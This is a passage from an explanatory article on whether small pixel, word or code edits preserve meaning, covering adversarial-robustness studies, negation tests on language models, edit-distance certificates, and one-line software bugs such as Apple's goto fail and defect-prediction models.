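| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

With a limit on the number of pixels changed instead, the program succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, and the successful changes altered about 26 pixels on average. By comparison, people all agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

A limit of 0.4 is about 25 times the limit in the ImageNet test, and it allows large changes to a picture that is nearly all black and white. An editor can dim an old stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new one by brightening the background from 0 to 0.4. With a limit of 0.5, the editor could turn every digit into the same uniform grey.

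Researchers had nevertheless built models to withstand changes of this size. One was mathematically proven to give the original label for 87 percent of the test digits after any change up to 0.4. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people only 12 percent of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the answer would stay the same, and on most of these images the right answer had changed. On the 100 images made by the program, the model matched the original label 96 percent of the time and people's labels 63 percent.

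Adversarial training made this kind of error more common. Among digits that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new labels 33 percent of the time, while a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 never did. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with different limits and found that agreement with people fell as the limit rose. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary one.

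A model with this flaw can still score well because the standard test digits are clean and centred, and none of them look like the altered ones. The digits also contain clues that people don't use but a model can rely on to pass the test. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it remains a good clue when every pixel moves by up to 0.4.

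A budget of 0.4 on digits is extreme, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled those 2,629 images. If the three people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy over the whole set would be 90.46 percent. The estimate that about 10 percent of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this figure.

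By a stricter count, the figure is 7.3 percent, or 727 images. At most one of the four raters labelled each of these images correctly, and none did so with high confidence. For 39 percent of these images, most of the raters chose the same wrong label as the model, so the attack had made the object look like something else, not just blurred it.

Three raters, all from the research team, are too few to support either figure well. They also got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and some are hard to recognise. The attack targeted an unusually robust model, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks on robust models fool people more easily. This is probably because faint noise has little effect on such models, so an attack has to alter shapes and shading that people also rely on. The 10 percent therefore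 shouldn't be read as the share of images spoiled by attacks on ordinary models.

Fort has since reported similar cases at 8/255. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of labels, mostly labelled an altered picture of a house as a road and an altered picture of the sea as a mountain, as the attacked model had. The demonstration was informal and used only two images, but it supports the same conclusion.

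In larger photographs, a small object may take up so few pixels that a modest L_2 change can replace it. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L_2 distance of 19, and also show random noise of the same norm that nobody would notice. A distance of 19 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image would change each colour value by only about 12/255. A model that is robust to every change of this size would therefore fail to recognise the pineapple.

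### Large changes that leave the picture the same

Norms compare the values at each position, so moving an object slightly can produce a huge distance. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, it still shows the same stripes, but every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. For an image with 150,528 values, the L_2 distance between the two pictures is 388, the largest possible and the same as the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one.

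Photographs change less, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but the distances are still large. Sharif and colleagues give two examples from earlier work, 32 by 32 pixel images of a dog and a horse, each slightly rotated and shifted. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the L_2 distance was at least 15.83, and the L_infinity distance was at least 0.87. If each value could change by at most 8/255, the L_2 distance could not exceed 1.74. People still see the same animals, but the classifier classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck.

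Robustness to small pixel changes doesn't solve this problem. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that models adversarially trained against L_infinity changes remained vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. These far exceed the L_infinity limit used in training, so the training never includes them.

Recolouring has the same effect on distance. If a pure red car fills a quarter of a 224 by 224 image, painting it pure blue produces an L_2 distance of about 158, roughly 26 times that of changing every value by 4/255, but the picture still shows a car. If the picture shows a traffic light whose red lamp covers 100 pixels, turning the lamp green produces a distance of only 14, yet a driver who relies on the picture could cause a crash. Rotation is also harmless only within limits that depend on the picture. A slightly tilted 6 is still a 6, but half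 a turn makes it a 9.

### Robust models and disputed images

Each altered image so far has an original, so researchers can measure how far the image has moved from it. In a 2026 study, Reznik and colleagues made images that had no original, so no norm limits how far they lie from any photograph. They searched an image generator's output for pictures that two robust classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example one as a golden retriever and the other as a lion. Using the four ImageNet models in the table above and eight categories, they produced 1,008 such images. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

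On images designed to set it against another model, each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time, which is about chance. The average over the four had to be about 50 percent, because the two classifiers being compared always gave opposite answers and the participant had to pick one of them. But one model could still have done much better than the rest. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, a model that shared people's categories agreed with them about 86 percent of the time. None of the four came close, even on images where all ten participants gave the same answer.

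Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Across these 17 models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy under attack and agreement with people. With so few models, they could easily have missed a weak link, but probably not a strong one.

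None of this contradicts the robust accuracies, which cover only small changes to real photographs. The study adds evidence about images beyond that budget. Current classifiers trained to ignore faint noise largely do not seem to divide up images the way people do. However, Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 study that compared robust models with ordinary ones on digits and small photographs, and people tended to side with the robust model.

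### The case for norm budgets

Mądry and colleagues adopted the L_infinity budget as a natural starting point, not as a full account of what people see, and named better measures of similarity as an important direction for future research. They wanted to ask a precise question. Earlier defences often came with no clear statement of what they protected against, so nobody could tell whether a new attack would get through. With a budget, the claim that no permitted change alters the answer is either true or false for a given model and image, and researchers can search for a counterexample or try to prove that none exists.

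There was also a reason to measure changes by L_infinity rather than L_2. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compares pairs of MNIST digits and finds a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart by L_2. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.25 produces an L_2 distance of 7, so by this norm the digit 7 is closer to the 9 than to a noisy copy of itself. By L_infinity, the noisy copy is correctly the closer of the two, at a distance of 0.25 compared with 0.996 for the 9. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that people can easily read digits with this much noise.

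Very small budgets also avoid most problems with labels. If people can rarely see a change of 1/255, it will hardly ever make one bird look like another to them, so a classifier that gives a new answer has almost certainly made a mistake. This is true however poorly the norm measures perception. Even at 8/255, about nine in ten of the attacked CIFAR-10 images still fit their label.

Critics reply that attackers have no reason to respect the budget. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* points out that many systems process millions of images with nobody watching, so an attacker can use a sticker or an obvious alteration just as well as faint noise. This is a fair objection to treating robust accuracy as a measure of security. The test is still useful, because a model that fails on invisible changes has a defect whether or not anyone exploits it.

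A low score at 1/255 is therefore good evidence against a classifier. Scores at larger budgets are harder to interpret unless people also look at the attacked images, because some apparent errors may be correct labels for the altered images. When Bartoldson and colleagues excluded the 727 images that no longer fit their labels, their model's accuracy rose from 73.71 to 79.49 percent.

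## How far can one word move the meaning of a text, and how much rewording leaves it unchanged?

An image can change by an amount too small to see. The smallest edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole symbol, and the text's meaning may depend on that symbol. In the pairs below, each word, number or punctuation mark inside a sentence counts as one symbol, and capital letters and final full stops don't count.

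| Change | Original | Altered version | Edits | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped negation | The patient is not allergic to penicillin | The patient is allergic to penicillin | 1 | No |
| "Must" to "may" | Staff must report every leak | Staff may report every leak | 1 | No |
| Shifted decimal point | Give 1.5 mg of morphine | Give 15 mg of morphine | 1 | No |
| Swapped parties | The tenant owes the landlord 900 euros | The landlord owes the tenant 900 euros | 2 | No |
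| Moved comma | If the pressure rises slowly, open the valve | If the pressure rises, slowly open the valve | 2 | No |
| Reformatted list | Check the oil, the brakes, the lights and the horn | Check: – the oil – the brakes – the lights – the horn | 5 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | The patient is not allergic to penicillin | Penicillin causes this patient no allergic reaction | 7 | Yes |
| Translation | The patient is not allergic to penicillin | Le patient n'est pas allergique à la pénicilline | 7 | Yes |

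A limit of two edits would allow all five changes of meaning and reject all three faithful rewrites. The pairs are hand-picked, so they don't show how common each kind of change is. The counts also depend on the unit. Ellis and colleagues stripped punctuation from their medical transcripts before scoring them, and doing the same here would make the moved comma count as no change.

### Why reversals are short

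Languages mark negation, obligation and quantity with single words such as "not", "must" and "all". *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) uses sentence pairs that differ only in negation, written in four languages. The main marker is "not" in English, "không" in Vietnamese, a single character in Chinese and the two-part "ne … pas" in French.

The effect of such a word doesn't depend on its length, because it acts on the whole statement around it. In logic, one symbol turns any statement P into not-P, however long P is. Adding "None of these obligations is binding" to a 10,000-word contract lengthens the text by only 0.06 percent but removes every obligation in it.

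Faithful rewrites take many edits because changing one word often forces other changes. If "penicillin" becomes the subject of the sentence, the verb has to change and "the patient" has to move. Levenshtein distance has no edit for moving a phrase, so each moved word can count twice. Turning "Before you open the valve, close the pump" into "Close the pump before you open the valve" takes seven edits: three to delete "close the pump", three to insert it at the front, and one to delete the comma.

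Changing one word doesn't always alter a text's meaning, nor does extensive rewording always preserve it. Replacing "doctor" with "physician" usually keeps the meaning, while a complete rewrite of a contract can easily change who owes what.

### Testing language models on single words

In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) used this contrast to test whether models can recognise a paraphrase. They published 108,463 pairs of sentences that share most of their words, some of them paraphrases and some not. To make the pairs, they swapped words within sentences or translated sentences into another language and back. People then judged whether the results were fluent and whether the sentences in each pair meant the same thing.

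"Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain exactly the same words but differ in meaning. PAWS is a collection of sentence pairs that share many words, and it tests whether models can tell which pairs also share a meaning. The best models of the time, trained on earlier collections, got fewer than 40 percent of the pairs right, while random guessing would get about half. The earlier collections lacked pairs with similar words but different meanings, so the models had probably learned to treat shared words as shared meaning. When Zhang and colleagues added PAWS pairs to the training data, accuracy rose to 85 percent.

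*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) offers a more general design. A contrast set is a sample of inputs x′ close to a test item x, with d(x, x′) < ε, each with its own correct label. A model counts as consistent only if it gets every input in the set right. If a model gets each of four inputs right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it is consistent on only 66 percent of such sets. The experts who write contrast sets look for nearby inputs where the label changes, whereas robustness benchmarks for images assume that every input near x keeps its label.

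Models have improved greatly since then, but an added "not" still causes errors. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks. For example, the right answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" is any city except Madrid. For the questions each model had originally answered correctly, they counted how often it changed its answer after the negation. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 60.3 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 48.0 percent. The range across eight models was 28.9 to 62.6 percent. In the remaining cases, the right answer changed but the model's answer didn't, which makes them invariance examples in text.

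The models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined the inner workings of four open models to find out why. Negation weakens the original answer inside the model and strengthens a favourite alternative of the same kind, such as Paris. If the original answer has enough support, the model still gives it.

People rarely ask what isn't the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably treat the question as a typing error. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but models may fail more often on such odd questions than in ordinary use.

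*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) describes a more realistic test called NevIR, in which a system must rank documents for two opposite queries. In one pair, the first query asks what to do if a friend has a seizure, and the second asks what to avoid. The queries differ by one word, and a search engine that ranked the same page first for both could present a list of dangerous mistakes as advice. Training can fix some of these problems. On two other tests in the paper, where models must judge whether one sentence follows from another, they score close to the maximum after training on similar examples.

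### Wrong words in medical transcripts

In the study by Ellis and colleagues, word error rate was only weakly correlated with the clinicians' ratings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.21 for 278 patient utterances. Transcripts with a significant clinical impact had a word error rate about 15 percentage points higher, on average, than those with none.

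Two of their examples show how word error rate can mislead. A doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient's reply began "Not throat, but", which the software transcribed as "not so but". The transcript lost the patient's denial of a closing throat, which can be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The clinicians judged the impact significant, although the word error rate was only 0.12. Another patient answered a question about nausea and vomiting with "been feeling fine actually", and the software wrote "it's sitting fine actually". The word error rate was higher, at 0.33, but the clinicians judged that the mistake had no impact.

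Both transcripts contain two word errors. Their error rates differ because the first patient said 17 words and the second said 6, not counting fillers such as "uh". One error in the first transcript is only an extra "i", so all the danger comes from the other.

Drug names cause similar trouble. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) points out that writing "ampicillin" in place of "amoxicillin" counts as one word error, while "high tension" in place of "hypertension" counts as two. A doctor could probably guess what "high tension" should be, but the two antibiotics have different uses, and a transcript with the wrong one would look normal. The study also tried a version of word error rate that focuses on medical terms, but that version counts one error in both cases.

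*Clinical BERTScore* (2023) collected 18 clinicians' preferences among transcripts of 149 medical sentences. A measure designed for clinical speech matched those preferences more closely than word error rate did.

### An overtime dispute over a comma

In 2014, delivery drivers in Maine sued Oakhurst Dairy for unpaid overtime. The state's overtime law exempted workers who did certain jobs with perishable food, and its list of those jobs ended with "storing, packing for shipment or distribution of". The drivers distributed food but didn't pack it. The exemption applied to them if "distribution" was a separate item on the list, but not if the last item was packing, whether for shipment or for distribution.

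A lower court agreed with the dairy, but a federal appeals court reversed. Barron (2017) wrote in *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy*, "For want of a comma, we have this case." A comma after "shipment" would have made distribution clearly exempt.

The missing comma was only one factor in the decision. Maine's drafting manual tells legislators to leave out the comma before the last item in a list, so its absence proved little. The drivers argued that every other exempt activity ended in "-ing", but "distribution" didn't. The dairy replied that if "packing" was the last activity, there should have been an "or" before it. Barron concluded that the text was ambiguous. Maine law requires courts to interpret ambiguous wage laws in favour of their protective purpose, so the drivers won.

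The dairy agreed to pay 127 drivers $5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oakhurst Dairy's $5M Settlement Driven by Grammar Rules* (2018). Lexis Legal News (2018) reported that a federal judge gave the settlement final approval in June 2018.

In LegalFix's *section 664*, the list now ends with "packing for shipment; or distributing of". The new list is nine edits from the old one. Seven replace a comma with a semicolon, which doesn't affect anyone's pay. The other two add a semicolon after "shipment" and change "distribution" to "distributing", which settles the question the court had found unclear.

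### What a Levenshtein certificate promises

Some researchers try to prove that small edits can't change a classifier's answer. *RS-Del* (2023) defines an edit distance certificate of radius r as a guarantee that the classifier gives the same answer to a text x and to every text within r edits of it. The method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, described earlier, obtains such guarantees by limiting the effect of each edit inside the network. RS-Del instead deletes words at random:

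1. Delete each token of the text with probability p, and let an ordinary classifier label what is left. Do this many times and choose the label with the most votes.
2. Suppose someone replaces r tokens of the text. With probability p^r, the random deletions remove all r of them, and what is left is the same as it would have been for the original. Each label's share of the votes can therefore change by at most 1 − p^r.
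3. The winning label might lose that much and the runner-up might gain it. If the winner leads by more than 2(1 − p^r), no replacement of r tokens can change the result.

*CERT-ED* (2024), which applies this approach to text, shows that substitutions are the worst case, so the same limit also covers insertions and deletions. Suppose p is 0.9 and the vote is 98 percent to 2 percent, a lead of 0.96. The certificate then covers six edits, since 2(1 − 0.9^6) is about 0.94. It doesn't cover seven, since the value rises to about 1.04, which is more than the lead.

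The vote shares come from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also takes a lot of computing. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) compares faster methods with a baseline that runs the classifier 2,000 times. The method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues needs one run, but *AdaptDel* (2025) reports that this method's accuracy and guarantees are significantly lower than random deletion's.

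As with the certified digit classifier, a valid guarantee can force a classifier to make an error. Suppose a classifier sorts sentences by whether they describe a valve as safe, and it has a certificate of radius 1 for "The valve is not safe to open", meaning that no one-word edit can change its answer. It must then give the same answer when someone deletes "not", so one of the two answers is wrong.

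Random deletion makes such mistakes hard to avoid. If p is 0.9, "not" is missing from about nine in ten of the shortened copies, so deleting it from the original can shift the vote by at most 10 percentage points. The method is robust because it limits the influence of every word, including words that should matter a great deal.

Certificates are more useful when no single word decides the label. A long report of a football match is still about sport after almost any small edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used 50 news articles to test a classifier that sorts news into real and fake. For 75.33 percent of the texts, they could prove that the classifier's answer was correct and would survive any two single-character edits. For short extracts from film reviews, the best figure was 1.83 percent. Longer texts were also easier to certify within the same collection. The review extracts certified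 against one edit averaged 127 characters, compared with 98 for the rest. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that changing one character is likely to affect the meaning of a longer text less.

*CluCERT* (2025) extends certificates to large language models and measures changes by the number of replaced tokens. It guarantees the same answer whichever replacements an attacker chooses, so it treats changing "not" to "now" the same as a misspelling. Some earlier certificates avoid this by allowing a word to change only to one on a short list of synonyms, so their guarantees depend on the quality of that list.

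### Synonyms that change the meaning

Programs that test classifiers by swapping words face the same difficulty. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented TextFooler, a program that replaces words with similar ones to make a model change its answer. They reported that the altered texts kept their meaning and grammar, and that people still labeled them correctly.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested individual word swaps made by TextFooler and three similar programs. They showed online workers 100 swaps from each program, with a few words of context, and asked whether each swap preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). TextFooler had the highest average, 3.47, and the lowest was 1.85. 24 percent of TextFooler's swaps scored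 above 5 ("somewhat agree").

One of the programs takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Its average was 3.83 when workers saw only the two words, but 2.70 when they saw the swap in context. The likely reason, according to *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), is that such programs ignore differences between a word's senses. "Shiny" is a synonym of "bright", but not in "a bright student".

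These programs usually change several words in a text, and each swap is another chance to change the meaning. If 24 percent of swaps keep the meaning and a text contains three independent swaps, all three keep it only 1.4 percent of the time. Hauser and colleagues used this kind of calculation to estimate that 96 to 99 percent of successful attacks did not preserve meaning. This standard is strict, because one bad swap disqualifies a text.

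Word swaps do much better if the altered text only has to keep its label. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap. The sentiment stayed the same for 85 percent of the original texts, and for 71 percent of the slightly altered versions on which the swap had fooled the model. These findings are compatible with those of Hauser and colleagues because a swap can change a text's meaning without changing its sentiment. For example, replacing "thriller" with "documentary" in a glowing review changes the kind of film it describes, but the review is still positive.

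The wording of the question also affects how people judge similarity. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people may call two sentences "similar" because only a few words differ, even if their meanings differ, and so may be judging the size of the change. The paper recommends asking explicitly whether the changes preserve the meaning.

### Harmless edits, and models that react to them

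Most slips in ordinary writing do readers no harm. Hardly anyone would misread "The valve is nto safe to open." Peterson's calculation showed that most single typing errors produce something that isn't a real word, so a reader can usually spot the error and work out what the writer meant. Formatting changes are usually even safer. A list of parts to check means the same with commas, dashes or line breaks.

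Speech transcripts also contain harmless differences. The clinicians rated 298 transcripts for Ellis and colleagues, most often as having no impact. Twenty of the 298 differed from what the patient said only in fillers such as "um".

Changes that readers would ignore can strongly affect a language model's output. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, gave models a few sample questions before each real one and varied only the character that separated the samples. They tried 30 characters, including commas and hash signs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. A tester could rank any of these models first by choosing the separator.

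GPT-4o scored 78.59 percent with "@" as the separator and 32.97 percent with "?". That gap is larger than a typical change of separator would produce. The average over all separators was 69.30 percent, with a standard deviation of 8.80 points, so the score with "?" was about four standard deviations below the average. All four models date from 2024, so current models may react differently.

These figures measure an effect on models only, since the questions and correct answers stayed the same and a person taking the test would hardly notice the separator. Larger models weren't necessarily less sensitive to it. On a test of common sense, the gap was 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 29.1 for the 8B version. Naming the separator in the prompt helped more than using a larger model. When Su and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B which character separated the samples, its MMLU score rose by 14.2 points.

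## How often does a small code change do harm?

A reader can usually work out what a mistyped sentence means, but a computer follows a program exactly as written. Many typing mistakes in code do no damage because the compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, rejects them. The dangerous mistakes leave a valid program that does something the programmer didn't intend.

### A duplicated line and a missing equals sign

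In February 2014, Apple fixed a bug in the code that its phones and computers used to check a server's identity before opening an encrypted connection. ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014) reproduces the faulty function, which is in the language C. In simplified form, with line numbers, the important part works like this:

```
1  if (adding the connection details to the hash fails)
2      goto fail;
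3      goto fail;
4  if (finishing the hash fails)
5      goto fail;
6  check the server's signature against the hash
7  fail: clean up and return the error code
```

The programmer meant each "goto fail" to run only if the step above it failed, and to jump to line 7, which reports the error. But in C, an "if" without braces controls only the next statement. Line 3 looks as if it belongs to the condition in line 1, but it runs even when line 1 succeeds. The error code is then still 0, which means "no error", so the function jumps to line 7 and reports success without reaching the signature check in line 6.

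The edit is one duplicated line, or three tokens counting the semicolon. Cuoq (2014), in *An interesting SSL implementation bug*, called the mistake "rather banal". But its effect was serious, because the signature proves that a server is not an impostor. Michael Tsai's blog post *Apple’s SSL/TLS Bug* (2014) quotes the public vulnerability entry, according to which an attacker could exploit the bug by signing with any private key or leaving out the signature. Anyone in control of a wireless network could have posed as a bank's website to the phones connected to it. Apple warned in a notice, reproduced in *goto fail* (2014), that such an attacker could capture or modify the data.

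The duplicate would have been harmless if braces had enclosed lines 2 and 3, because the program would always have jumped away before reaching it.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, came close to a worse failure in November 2003. An intruder got into a server that held a copy of its source code and added two lines to wait4, a function programs use to wait for other programs to finish. The lines looked like a check for an invalid combination of options, but the intruder had written "uid = 0", which in C sets the user's ID to 0, instead of "uid == 0", which compares the ID with 0.

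User 0 is the administrator, so any program that called wait4 with those options would have gained full control of the machine. The function would then have continued without reporting an error, because C treats an assignment of 0 as false. One more equals sign would have made the two lines harmless. Developers noticed the change because the main copy of the code had no record of it, and it never reached a released version.

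In *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, Purushothaman and Perry cite an older case from the programmer Gerald Weinberg, in which changing a single character cost a company $1.6 billion. They point out that developers judge the risk of one-line changes mostly by intuition and stories like this one, and they set out to measure that risk.

### How often one-line changes introduce errors

Purushothaman and Perry wanted to test an industry expert's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong. They studied a subsystem of nearly 2 million lines from a Lucent telephone switch's software, which developers had worked on for two decades. Each of their 72,258 change records covers everything that one work request changed in one file. A one-line edit therefore doesn't count as a one-line change if the same request also altered other lines of that file.

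Nearly 10 percent of the changes involved a single line, and fewer than 4 percent of those introduced an error. The rate was about 2 percent for inserting a line and nearly 5 percent for modifying one. Larger changes introduced errors more often, and nearly half of those with more than 500 lines introduced at least one.

Most one-line changes did no harm, and the expert was wrong by a factor of more than ten, at least for this system. But with a 4 percent risk per change, a team that makes 100 such changes has a 98 percent chance of introducing at least one error, if errors are independent.

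Purushothaman and Perry counted a change as faulty if a later request changed the same lines to fix a bug. They recognised bug fixes by words such as "fix", "bug" and "error" in the request's description.

This method may attribute a bug to a change made after the bug already existed, although Purushothaman and Perry saw no sign of this in a sample. It also misses errors that nobody found and errors that a change caused in another part of the program. Both omissions would make the measured rate too low.

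The method also tends to make large changes look worse. A 500-line change leaves 500 lines that a later bug fix might touch, so it would be blamed more often than a one-line change even if bug fixes landed on lines at random. This may explain some of the rise with size.

Purushothaman and Perry found no credible evidence that deleting fewer than ten lines caused errors. But a later fix can't change a line that has already been deleted, so their method could easily miss harmful deletions, such as the programming equivalent of deleting "not" from a warning.

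They suggest that the low error rate is partly due to the project's inspections, in which other developers read each change. They also admit that developers often skip inspections and tests for one-line changes because the risk seems small. If inspections help keep small changes safe, skipping them will make those changes more dangerous.

The figures look different if we calculate the risk per line. Suppose each line of a 500-line change has the same independent probability p of containing an error. For the whole change to have a 50 percent chance of at least one error, p must satisfy

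1 − (1 − p)^500 = 0.5

which gives p ≈ 0.0014, or 0.14 percent. A line that a developer changes on its own could therefore be almost 30 times as likely to contain an error as a line in a large change. This doesn't mean that splitting a large change into single lines would make it more dangerous. Large changes probably contain many routine lines, while a one-line change is often a correction to code that is already causing trouble.

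### Bugs that one statement can fix

In *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?*, Karampatsis and Sutton (2020) searched the history of 1,000 popular open-source Java projects. They found 883,982 commits (sets of changes that a developer saves together) whose descriptions suggested a bug fix. In 86,769 of these, about 10 percent, each edited place in the code needed only a one-statement change.

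About a third of the repaired statements fit one of 16 simple patterns. In 22,668 cases the developer used the wrong name, for example one variable in place of another. In 10,179 cases they called the wrong function, and in 1,842 they wrote "true" for "false" or the reverse. Karampatsis and Sutton chose patterns in which the program compiles before and after the repair, so the compiler gives no warning. They also ran SpotBugs, a popular tool that looks for suspicious code. It flagged only about 12 percent of the lines with these bugs, and its most sensitive setting produced more than 200 million warnings.

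The 10 percent is the share of repairs that are small, not the share of small changes that do harm. It also doesn't show that the original mistakes were small changes. If a developer writes 500 lines of new code with one wrong variable name, the repair changes one statement, but the change that introduced the bug was 500 lines long. The figure could also be too low, because the search left out any commit that mixed a one-statement repair with larger edits.

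*TSSB-3M* (Richter, 2022) is a much larger collection, drawn from more than 500,000 Python projects. It contains 3.34 million commits that fix a bug by changing only one statement, and at least 740,000 of these (22 percent) change a single token. To find them, Richter first collected about 28 million single-statement changes. About a third of those came from commits described as bug fixes, which suggests that a small change to a program is quite often a repair.

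Undoing any of these repairs would bring the bug back, so the collection also lists 3.34 million small edits that would break a program. Unlike the bugs that Zhu and colleagues planted, these bugs came from ordinary development.

Keyword searches like these are only fairly accurate. Karampatsis and Sutton checked 100 of their commits and found that 94 were bug fixes. Neither collection records how serious the bugs were, and some of those in the Java collection were in test code that users never run.

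### Larger changes are riskier on average

The telephone switch was only one system, but its pattern holds more widely. In 2013, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, studied more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. They described each change by 14 factors, which covered:

- how many files and parts of the system it touched;
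- how many lines it added and deleted, and how long the files already were;
- whether it was a bug fix;
- how often, how recently and by how many people the files had been changed before;
- how experienced the developer was.

They then trained a statistical model to predict which changes would introduce a defect. For most projects they identified the harmful changes much as Purushothaman and Perry had, by tracing the lines that a bug fix altered back to the change that last modified them. The model caught 64 percent of the harmful changes, and 34 percent of the changes it flagged were harmful.

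In both open-source and commercial projects, the number of files changed and the number of lines added relative to the file's length were among the most important signs of risk. In the open-source projects, being a bug fix was another. Bug fixes tend to be small, so judging them by size can understate their risk. In the telephone-switch data, roughly 40 percent of bug fixes introduced new bugs.

Kamei and colleagues also asked how a team should use limited review time. Suppose reviewers can read only 20 percent of all changed lines. If they choose changes at random, they will find about 20 percent of the harmful ones. If they start with the changes most likely to be harmful, they find only 5 percent in the open-source projects and 8 percent in the commercial ones, because those changes are so long that a few of them reach the limit. If they start with the changes that have the highest predicted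 risk per changed line, they find 35 percent. A large change is more likely to contain a defect, but reviewers may find more defects by spending the same time on several small changes.

The size of a code change alone predicts surprisingly well whether it is defective. Zhou, Han and Lo (2024) tested several models on six open-source projects in *Bridging Expert Knowledge with Deep Learning Techniques for Just-In-Time Defect Prediction*. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen defective change as riskier than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. A model using 14 factors averaged 0.687, while a model using only the number of added lines averaged 0.725. CodeBERT, a language model that uses the code itself as input, did only slightly better, at 0.739.

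The simple model always rates the change with more added lines as riskier, so its score means that in about 73 percent of pairs with one defective and one clean change, the defective change added more lines. This is good evidence that size helps predict risk, but in more than a quarter of pairs, the smaller change was the defective one.

### Severe incidents at Meta and Prime Video

Most of the defects in these studies were probably minor. Large companies also keep records of severe incidents and investigate each one to find the change responsible, which gives more reliable labels than searching for words like "fix".

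*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that Meta used to decide which code changes to hold back at sensitive times, such as weekends or the Black Friday sales. Its developers started with almost 100 possible factors and kept about a dozen. The model measures the size of a change by the number of added and deleted lines relative to the length of the file, and by the number of files. Other factors include whether the file or its folder has been involved in an earlier incident, whether it belongs to a critical service, the complexity of the code, the programming language and the author's experience.

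The researchers trained the model on 855,282 changes and tested it on 181,052 later ones, of which 305 had caused severe incidents. They compared it with a language model that reads each change's title, test plan and code, and that they had trained on past incidents. The counts below were calculated from their percentages.

| Riskiest changes held back | Number of changes | Incidents caught by Meta's model | Incidents caught by the language model |
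|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 9,050 | 57 (18.7%) | 80 (26.2%) |
| 10% | about 18,100 | 85 (27.9%) | 129 (42.3%) |
| 50% | about 90,500 | 258 (84.6%) | 270 (88.5%) |

Holding back a random 5 percent of changes would catch about 15 of the 305 harmful ones. Meta's model caught 57, or 18.7 percent, which is nearly four times as many, but it missed the other 248. More than 99 percent of the changes it held back would have done no severe harm. The half that the model rated safest still caused 47 incidents, about one for every 1,900 changes. Abreu and colleagues don't report results for size alone, so the 18.7 percent doesn't measure how well size predicts harm.

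Amazon's video service has published a comparison that does separate them. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, started from reports that Prime Video engineers must write after an incident, which identify the change that caused it. They collected 149 such changes and 2,831 safe ones, so that about 5 percent of the total were risky, as in normal operation. They described each change by 28 features in three groups:

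- the size of the change, such as added, deleted and modified lines and the number of files;
- the structure of the code, such as the length of the file, the number of functions, the number of possible paths through the code and how deeply conditions sit inside other conditions;
- the type of change, such as a correction or a new function, and violations of style rules.

They then trained the same kind of model on different combinations of these groups. In the table, precision is the share of flagged changes that were risky, and recall is the share of risky changes that the model flagged. F1 combines the two and is 1 for a perfect model.

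| Features used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.926 | 0.788 | 0.846 |
| Size only | 0.541 | 0.608 | 0.565 |
| Structure only | 0.853 | 0.778 | 0.809 |
| Type and style only | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.743 |
| All except size | 0.888 | 0.822 | 0.848 |

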